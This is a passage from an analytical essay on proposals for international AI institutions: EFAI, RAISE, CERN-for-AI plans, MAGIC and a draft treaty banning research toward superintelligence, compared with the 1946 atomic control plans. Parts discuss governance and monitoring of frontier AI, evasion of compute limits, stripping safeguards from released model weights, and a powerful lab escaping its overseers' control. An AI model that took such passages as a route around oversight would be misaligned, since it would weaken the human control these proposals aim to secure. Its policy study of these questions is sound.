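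He thought the timing was good because the EU and Canada were drawing closer. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had just proposed making Canada the EU's first "associate member", and Canada had committed 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years to its own AI computing. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that by November Canada had obtained access for its researchers and start-ups to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to the other machines that the EU funds. She adds that the EU and Canada together still do not match the giant computing centres in the United States.

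### RAISE and the gigafactories

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is the EU's pilot for AI in science. Prickett (2025), in *EU to RAISE a Unified AI Engine for Science*, describes a "virtual institute" that brings existing computers, data, money and researchers into one framework. RAISE has no central laboratory. The pilot is small, at €108 million according to Prickett and €107 million according to Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). *Intelligence artificielle* also gives a figure of more than €3 billion a year by 2028, but this is so much larger that it probably covers EU spending on AI research in general.

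In October 2026 the Commission added a scheme for private gifts, launching it at a summit in Dublin. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), the first donors included the chip designer Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the publisher Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Donors can give computing time, data, software licences, training or access to advanced models. Each must show sustained support for AI in science beyond its direct commercial interests.

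That condition is hard to apply, because a scientist who builds a research method around a donated model may become a paying customer when the donation ends. The scheme also does not resolve Koukoulopoulos's main complaint, because a researcher who uses a donated connection to a company's model still sends unpublished ideas to the company, unless the donor lets a public institution run the model on its own machines. RAISE usefully widens access to AI, but it gives scientists little control over the systems they depend on.

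The Commission has used the CERN comparison differently, to describe an investment partnership. In February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres known as AI gigafactories. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) presents these centres as necessary for the "open, collaborative development" of the most complex models. In a speech quoted in PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*, von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would serve "all our scientists and companies".

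McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported in July that the EU had offered €10 billion to firms that would build seven AI gigafactories, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. Companies will build and use these centres, so the gigafactories have little in common with a laboratory barred from commercial work. They matter here mainly because a European laboratory that needed far more compute would probably try to get it from them.

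### EFAI

Unlike RAISE, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will have a laboratory of its own. The French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2 December 2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators, with the European Commission. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment.

EFAI will be a non-profit public-private venture. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Public contributions, in cash or computing time, presumably make up the difference.

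Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026) gives the only figure for the amount of compute, 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The source is weak because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, no human reads them before publication, and this one summarises a report on another site. If the figure is right, the compute may be worth more than the private money. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, it would cost €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years.

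Le Fil IA also reports that EFAI will study new AI architectures (basic designs for models), such as models of the physical world. This matches earlier plans for a "European Frontier AI initiative", which appears to be the same project at a previous stage. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, described an internal document from February. The initiative's early priorities were agents, robots and other physical uses of AI, world models (which predict how an environment will change), and reinforcement learning (in which a system improves by trial and reward). Its funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

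Under those plans, the laboratory would work at the stage before a product exists and would produce spin-out companies. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes the aim of handing over successful projects once "private capital can take over". CFG likes the non-profit form because it frees researchers from pressure to release products and lets them try risky ideas that companies neglect. The commercial limit therefore applies only to the laboratory's own business. Companies that grow out of its research may sell whatever they like, and its private backers may well hope to own some of them.

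EFAI's founders also want both open research and European independence, and these aims can conflict. Le Fil IA describes the research as open, while the Élysée's title uses the word "sovereign", and Telecompaper describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. A laboratory can publish its methods and still give Europe independent skills and machines. The aims conflict when EFAI finds a method that would help American companies as much as European ones, and someone has to decide whether to publish it.

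At least one supporter of the earlier plan, CFG, argued against a civil-only rule. It wanted the laboratory to do "security-sensitive and dual-use work" under careful oversight, and listed reliable defence systems among the things trustworthy AI would make possible. EFAI's founders could reject this advice, but they would need an explicit clause like the one CERN's founders used. Neither non-profit status nor a promise of open research would stop a laboratory from accepting a defence contract if it published the results.

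The same is true of publication and project approval. From a general commitment to openness, a researcher can't tell whether a model's parameters must be published with the paper, or who may grant a delay. CFG recommended a board with technical and political members that can decide without consensus, because consensus had slowed earlier European ventures. CERN's two-thirds votes already avoid the need for consensus. Such a board could work quickly and still keep to its mandate if the statutes allow only the governments to change that mandate. Until EFAI has rules on these three points that bind its managers, it is better described as a non-profit laboratory with open aims than as a civil and open one.

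### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year would be equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. This is a lot for public research in Europe. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build European language models, announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours across four EU supercomputers. EFAI would have about ten times that every year. But each planned gigafactory is to have at least 100,000 chips, about nine times as many as EFAI.

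To convert the allocation to FLOP, assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One GPU-hour then gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

and the full year gives 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. EFAI would need its whole allocation for about three and a half years to match that run. Runs in late 2026 are almost certainly larger, although developers seldom publish the numbers. CFG estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. If compute has grown only that fast since Grok 4, a frontier run now takes around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about twenty years of EFAI's allocation. Newer chips that perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵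 operations a second would shorten that to about eight years.

These numbers are rough, especially the extrapolation from Grok 4. But no reasonable change in the assumptions would let EFAI train a frontier model by the usual methods within a year, particularly as its researchers will want to divide the chips among many experiments. EFAI seems to be betting that a new architecture will need much less compute, and Telecompaper's description of it as a laboratory that works on frontier models is accurate only if one does.

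The allocation restricts EFAI more tightly than its stated purpose does. It limits the scale of the laboratory's work, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. If the member states gave the laboratory a gigafactory to use, that limit would disappear without any change to the mandate.

Suppose EFAI succeeds and publishes an architecture that achieves the same ability with a tenth of the compute. European universities could then do work that they couldn't do before. The companies with the most chips could also adopt it the same week and train models with ten times as much effective compute as before. Unless its own people use the results sooner than everyone else, an open laboratory with modest compute may help those companies more than it helps its founders, even though it was meant to make Europe less dependent on those companies.

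### The UN's non-military panel

The United Nations already has one international AI body limited to non-military work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve as individuals. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and summarise it in an annual report, which is meant to inform governments without telling them what to do.

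The panel has no laboratory, so the rule restricts what it may assess. Autonomous weapons, software that selects targets and the use of AI in military command fall outside its mandate. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

The panel can still study much dual-use research. It can report on a model that finds flaws in software as a civil risk, because the model threatens hospitals and banks, even though armies want the same model. But it could not examine what an army might do with it. This would leave a large gap in the panel's account of how dangerous AI is overall, because some of the worst possible accidents are military.

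The exclusion probably made the panel easier to create. Governments that would never let outsiders assess their weapons programmes could accept a panel that didn't try to, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. But this shows only that states will agree to a civil-only rule for a group that reads and summarises research. The panel has no chips that anyone could divert to military work and no unpublished methods worth stealing, so its rule has come under little pressure. Similar rules have come under more pressure at institutions that spend large research budgets.

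### When open and safe conflict

A civil laboratory with good intentions can still publish something dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a model for finding medicines, which was neither military nor secret, and reversed one of its goals so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

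The seriousness of the problem depends on what the laboratory releases. Someone who reads a paper about a new architecture still needs chips, data and engineers to build the model. Anyone who downloads a finished model's parameters can remove its safeguards with some further training, and the laboratory cannot recall the parameters after releasing them.

Defenders of openness have a good reply while the public laboratory's models are no stronger than the open-weight models already available. Releasing another such model adds little to what criminals can already download, and it gives independent researchers another system to examine. This reply no longer holds if the laboratory succeeds in building a model that can do things no downloadable model can.

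CFG's plan for a European "CERN for AI" asks for openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", but someone has to apply those terms to each result. The laboratory could reduce the number of hard cases by keeping the parameters of the strongest models on its own computers and letting scientists use the models there. This would suit Koukoulopoulos's system well, since its users need a model's answers more than a copy of the model. The laboratory could also refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a model that proved worse than expected. Researchers who want to study the inside of a model would lose some access, although the laboratory could admit some of them as visitors.

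Outsiders would rely on the laboratory's openness to know that it does no military work. Any exception that lets it withhold results for safety weakens that check, because a military project can then look much like a dangerous civil one from outside. The council could require a public list of everything withheld, with a reason and a review date, and let representatives of all the member states read the material. That would restore most of the check, but it would also give every member government access to each dangerous result. This is tolerable among seven European allies but much harder to accept in a body that includes both the United States and China.

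## The case for a body that builds frontier AI itself

A safety-only laboratory would leave companies to build the strongest models, and an open civil laboratory would probably have to do the same because it would lack the compute. Some advocates think both laboratories would give up the most important part of the work. They argue that researchers can't make frontier AI safe without building it, and that the dangerous work should happen in one place, where many governments can supervise it.

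### Why testing other people's models may not be enough

Testers can describe a finished model's faults, but only its developer can change the design or training that produced them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that testing after training may come too late, because a model can gain dangerous abilities during training. They want supervisors who watch the training and can stop it. They also hope to replace today's models, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, with designs whose limits developers can state in advance. To do that, a laboratory would have to train new models, and eventually large ones, because a design that is safe only at a small size would be of little use.

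Miles Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay he wrote after leaving OpenAI, that a joint laboratory could let outside scientists study the inner workings of its strongest models without releasing the parameters. The scientists could work on site or through a specially built connection.

Brundage's main argument is about competition between companies. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Several companies are also close in capability, so any that stops to fix a problem may fall behind. A joint project far ahead of everyone else would have time to stop and fix problems, and a careless rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. He also thinks a joint project would be fairer, since everyone bears the risk of superhuman AI and no single company or government should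 take that risk on their behalf.

These arguments support different institutions. One more public laboratory would be enough for researchers to build models and study them from the inside. The argument about competition holds only if the other developers join the project, fall far behind it or stop.

### A European laboratory with security tiers

CFG's plan for a European "CERN for AI" places the fewest demands on other developers. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan in detail and estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, most of it for computing centres. That is around thirty times EFAI's initial funding.

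The laboratory's mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society. The second aim excludes very little. The laboratory would work on basic research into reliability, large models that use the results, applications such as managing power grids, and hardware. At least 25 per cent of spending on compute and staff would go to the basic research, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect spending to shift towards quick successes otherwise. This guarantees a minimum of safety work, but up to three-quarters of that spending could go to building and applying models.

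The structure comes partly from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Programme directors would have wide freedom to hire people and award grants for five to seven years. Each would first spend three months defending a plan to the laboratory's leaders and a panel of independent experts. The leaders would then assign the programme to a lower or upper security tier. Lower-tier programmes would mostly run through networks of universities and companies. Upper-tier programmes, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, would almost always go to in-house teams with very few outside partners.

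Membership would follow the same division. Full members would vote and have access to the upper tier, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. The full members would initially be the EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would publish its models at first. When a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license its parameters to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and allow access only through queries.

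Unlike CERN's Article II, which limits what physicists may work on, these tiers limit who may learn about the work. Nobody would have to decide whether a project counts as safety research, because a risky project would move to a more secure building. But CERN relies on thousands of visitors to make secret work difficult, and this laboratory would let the fewest outsiders see its most dangerous research.

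Petropoulos and colleagues offer several substitutes. A Mission Alignment Board of independent experts would audit the laboratory and publish some of its findings. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and the public would learn what the models could do, including models still in training. Representatives of the member governments would approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. The laboratory would also agree in advance on extra checks for when its models reached certain abilities. The audit board looks like the weak point because its members would propose their own successors, although the governments would have to approve them.

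The plan would do little to reduce competition. American and Chinese companies would carry on as before, and Europe would join the race. The plan's supporters can accept this because a stronger European economy is one of their aims.

### A coalition of companies and countries

Brundage wants the competitors to join his "CERN for AI", a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many companies and countries, perhaps across several sites, and in time become the leading developer. Members would first design secure chips and data centres, aiming for the highest level of protection against theft on a scale from the think tank RAND. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building stronger systems. They would combine their compute and training secrets only after that, to take AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share the benefits, mostly through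 weaker versions of the system.

Brundage's proposal limits the order in which members do the work. They would have to be able to protect their best methods before pooling them, because otherwise a thief could take everything at once. But Brundage expects the stages to overlap, and capabilities would keep advancing during the early ones. The members would also need to decide when a system was safe enough to scale up. Brundage suggests a public debate about how much risk to accept and gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as an example, though it is hard to see what test could establish a figure that small.

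Brundage defines the project as civilian, but he calls military use one of the hardest questions and considers allowing defensive military work. The project would deal only with the most capable systems and leave weaker AI to everyone else.

To get started, one company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also promise to contribute only if enough others did. Brundage would like the United States to lead from the beginning and thinks China's involvement can't be delayed for long. Companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation. He presents this as one scenario worth debating and is not sure it is the right plan.

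### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) goes furthest. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to work on AI above a set level of capability. Because nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, Hausenloy and colleagues would use compute as a stand-in. Signatory states would require cloud companies to block any training run above a compute limit, and would later control the supply of advanced chips.

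In 2023 they suggested a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. EFAI would pass that cap in about two and a half days, on the assumptions used above for its chips, and the run that produced Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow. An exclusive body founded now would therefore need a much higher cap, or its members would have to outlaw much work that is already routine.

MAGIC's scientists could work on any subject, but they would have to put safety before capability. They would first try to build systems that were as capable as existing models and that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they could slowly build stronger ones. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This is the strictest internal limit in the three plans and the hardest to apply, because nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is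 little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind.

Unlike CERN, MAGIC would also be secretive. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Safety results that let small models do more could also help companies build more capable large ones, as EFAI's published methods might. The laboratory would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

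Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether states would agree to such a ban. A group of American advisers once faced the same question about a different technology.

### How the atomic planners of 1946 drew the line

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired them. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After seven weeks they produced what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

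In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously gave up their initial idea that states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Developing atomic power and developing a bomb involved many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they inspected. Most important, states that competed in atomic energy would suspect one another whatever the inspectors reported.

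The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed making certain operations illegal for everyone except an international Atomic Development Authority. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what its owner wanted the uranium for. The report called an activity "dangerous" if the installation, as built or after small changes, would solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making the weapon. A "safe" activity could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended, or could do so only with great difficulty.

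| "Dangerous": for the Authority alone | "Safe": open to states and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors with denatured fuel |
| Reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Power reactors with denatured fuel, under light supervision |
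| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

Denatured fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with a material that was supposed to make it useless for a bomb but still usable in a reactor. Power reactors were the doubtful case, but Barnard and colleagues thought that a state that seized the fuel from one would need two or three years to make a few weapons, which would give other states time to react.

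*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) argues against letting the Authority control everything, because a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might lose public support. Leaving the safe work to others would also keep the Authority's experts in touch with outside scientists and help prevent bureaucratic inbreeding.

The Authority would do its own research, including on atomic explosives. Barnard and colleagues had two reasons. Interesting work would attract able people, who could also work as inspectors, and an organisation that did not understand the latest methods would fail to recognise a new route to the bomb. Advocates of a frontier AI laboratory argue similarly that supervisors need to build the systems themselves.

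The planners also expected parts of their list to prove wrong. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and they wanted the Authority to re-examine it constantly. The founding charter would settle the clear cases. For the rest, it would specify which changes the Authority could make alone and which needed approval from a United Nations body or the member states. The planners did not decide how the Authority would take back an activity in which states had already invested.

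That problem would have come up quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing in the planners' sense is not technically possible. Power reactors were on the safe list because some of the best-informed people in the world mistakenly believed that denatured fuel would make them safe. This supports the planners' case for a research body, which might have found the error. It also shows how much could depend on whether the charter let the Authority act on its findings.

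### Baruch's version and why it failed

President Truman's government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and he announced his own version at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. OSTI's *International Control* describes one major change, which concerned enforcement. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators and wanted to remove the Security Council veto in such cases. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he also gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets early on, while the United States could still have withdrawn and kept its bombs.

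Even the original plan had a timing problem, because it let the United States keep making bombs for an unspecified period while other states opened their territory to surveyors. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

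Neither side tried very hard to compromise. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* complained that Baruch treated any suggested change as sacrilege and gave Gromyko three days to agree. It also questioned the value of the punishments, since a state willing to break the treaty would probably refuse to be punished. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's files to show a little more movement on the Soviet side. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up.

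In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The episode therefore can't show whether the Authority would have worked or a softer American plan would have succeeded.

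A comparison with CERN is more informative, because the planners of 1946 tried to internationalise the parts of nuclear science that CERN's founders later left out. A frontier AI laboratory would try to do the same with AI.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of uranium

Brundage accepts that his plan resembles Baruch's and might fail in the same way, but he sees two advantages. First, private companies developed AI, so governments and armies have not controlled it from the start as they did the bomb. Second, advanced chips depend on very few firms, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to manufacture them. North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons on a small budget.

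Compute would thus play the part that uranium played in 1946. A training run above the cap would break the rule whatever its purpose, just as an unauthorised mine would have. This is the best feature of MAGIC's design, because a verifier would not need to decide whether a model was meant for medicine or for war, although monitoring training runs has its own difficulties.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Barnard and colleagues could rely on physics, since no bomb was possible without uranium. There is no known minimum amount of compute for a dangerous model, and better methods keep reducing the amount a developer needs. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap as methods improved. If the compute required for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within three or four years. More and more ordinary research would become illegal,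 and the monopoly would start to resemble the one the planners of 1946 thought nobody would tolerate.

An AI monopoly would also start late. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, but anyone can already download AI models that are not far behind the frontier, and no treaty can remove the copies people already have.

Brundage replies that the gap between the leader and everyone else may be what matters. If the coalition had the most chips and the best researchers, it could use its stronger AI to help others defend themselves against weaker systems. He concedes that this may not work for every danger. The ability to design biological weapons, for example, could be harmful however far ahead the coalition was.

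So a laboratory with an exclusive mandate would not need to separate permitted from forbidden research internally, but its members would have to stop others from doing the work reserved for it. They would need to monitor non-member states, research just below the cap, and their own staff. Brundage expects the coalition to track outsiders through surveillance and espionage, and would divide training secrets among its employees so that no one person could take them all. He recognises that dividing them too much could make it harder for the outside world to trust the project.

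### Who would control the laboratory

A single body with the world's strongest AI could also become too powerful for its members to control, and Brundage acknowledges that his plan could make matters worse in this way. He replies that governments can concentrate a technology in one place and still divide control over its use, as they do with electricity companies. Under his plan, decisions with higher stakes would need approval from more people, the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, and the project could choose some decision-makers by lot. He also argues that AI already threatens to concentrate power, so without a joint project, a few companies may hold that power with less supervision.

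That last point is strong. The comparison with electricity is less convincing, because a government that regulates a power company does not need the company's help to understand the rules. Brundage expects his project's AI to outperform any human organisation at well-specified computer tasks. The project's overseers might then need the laboratory's own AI to judge its proposals.

The planners of 1946 had a more physical safeguard: they would have placed the Authority's plants and stockpiles in several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have theirs. AI computing centres could be spread out in the same way, but a thief who copied a model's parameters at any site would have the whole model, not just a share as with a divided uranium stockpile. Each additional site would reduce the host country's power over the project and give thieves another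 place to steal the model. Hausenloy and colleagues accept a similar trade-off when they consider replacing MAGIC's single facility with a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

Supporters of exclusivity can argue that these dangers are worth accepting if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. But most of the restraint in MAGIC comes from the ban on everyone else, which would slow the race even without the laboratory. The laboratory is meant to make the ban easier to accept by giving members a share of the medicines and other benefits of advanced AI. Whether the laboratory is worth the concentration of power depends partly on whether states would accept a ban without it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch episode that a single monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

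## The case for restricting dangerous research everywhere instead

CERN's treaty kept the laboratory out of military work but had no effect on what its members did at home. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, the year before it signed the Convention, and France followed in 1960. A scope restriction applies only inside one institution and leaves anyone outside free to do the work it excludes.

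This did no harm in particle physics, but it matters a great deal when the excluded work is the source of the danger. A safety-only laboratory would train no frontier models, but companies would train as many as before. Some advocates therefore want governments to decide which AI research is too dangerous for anyone to do, ban it by treaty and appoint inspectors to enforce the ban. They regard a joint laboratory as optional at best.

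### Whether a joint laboratory is a distraction

Some campaigners go further and call the idea of a "CERN for AI" a distraction, partly because nobody agrees on what it means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed it publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017. When the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) announced a debate on the subject, it was still asking whether such a body should train frontier models, build useful applications or do basic research, and whether it should be a building, a network or a fund. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. People use it to mean a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier AI. A government can therefore endorse a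 "CERN for AI" without accepting any particular limit on what the body may research.

The campaigners consider three readings of the label. The first is a merger of the leading companies into one cautious project, with a pause everywhere else. They think this would make AI safer but don't expect it to happen, because the companies' leaders are rivals and even a smaller developer such as Mistral would resist. The second is a new public laboratory that builds its own models. European politicians are most likely to fund this version, but without a pause it would probably stay a few generations behind the companies and become one more competitor. The third is a centre for safety research. It could find that a model was dangerous, but no company would have to act on that.

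The case for restricting dangerous research everywhere depends on two beliefs. One is that a catastrophe could come within a few years, which leaves little time to build an institution that helps only indirectly. The other is that a lack of enforcement and political will holds back AI safety more than a lack of research does. Someone who rejects either belief could reasonably prefer an international laboratory.

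The campaigners would start with red lines, which are prohibitions that apply to every developer. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent figures signed, was published at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety initiated it with two partner organisations. Its drafters considered also asking for an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but left it out mainly to attract more signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since called for some form of international oversight, which would restrict their own companies.

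The campaigners also argue that prohibitions usually come before the institutions that enforce them. They cite the EU, which passed its AI Act before anyone had settled all the technical thresholds and set up its AI Office afterwards. They also cite the nuclear regime, but it developed in the opposite order. Governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970.

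Enforcement would also depend partly on research, because inspectors would need better ways to check what AI chips are doing. A joint laboratory could develop these methods, and it could be much smaller than most versions of a "CERN for AI". The campaigners have a stronger argument when they say that no amount of such research will make a company stop dangerous work.

### What a general ban would cover

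*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to write such a ban. It has fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each, and was written by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The team thinks this could take decades.

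The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. The ban on private uranium mines that American planners proposed in 1946 was attractive for the same reason.

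Article VIII restricts research only if it would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for training a model across scattered computers, outside monitored buildings, or for evading the compute limits;
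- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chips are on the list because a data centre with more efficient ones uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

A research division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Controlled research could continue if the government concerned monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be illegal everywhere, and so would funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

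Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could also keep using existing AI models. Scher and colleagues propose separate limits on training.

| Compute used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
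| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reported in advance; inspectors must approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of any larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility and admit inspectors. Under the earlier assumptions about EFAI's chips, the European laboratory would reach the first threshold in under 40 minutes. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because people have already downloaded many that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars, from these limits and even let them exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

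The draft restricts research as well as compute because better training methods would undermine its compute limits, just as they would undermine MAGIC's cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. Lowering the limit to keep up would eventually mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

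### Who could change the list, and who would be watched

The technical body's director-general could change the compute limits or the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states would send a representative to the research division and could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them. The list of restricted research could therefore change in a day, far faster than CERN's treaty, but every other member would have to follow rules that two governments could rewrite.

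Inspectors would also check training runs for signs of restricted research. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing restricted research. This is one of the draft's better ideas, because a new training method is of little use until somebody trains a model with it. But the check does not cover small runs, where researchers usually try new methods first.

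For the rest, governments would have to monitor researchers. Each would set up an agency to stay in touch with those working close to restricted research and to punish those who crossed the line. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they went to work next, and place auditors inside organisations whose work looked similar. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking.

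Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and millions more have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could plausibly keep track of the top companies' technical staff, but tracking everyone else would mean monitoring a whole profession.

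The United States or China could also block an inspection of its own laboratories. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Council unanimously approved the inspection. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That may be realistic, but it would leave smaller members dependent on what those services choose to share.

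### Objections to a general ban

Training research is restricted if it would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, but researchers often can't know that in advance. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. That looks like research on an application, so the exemption would probably have covered it until the results came in. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

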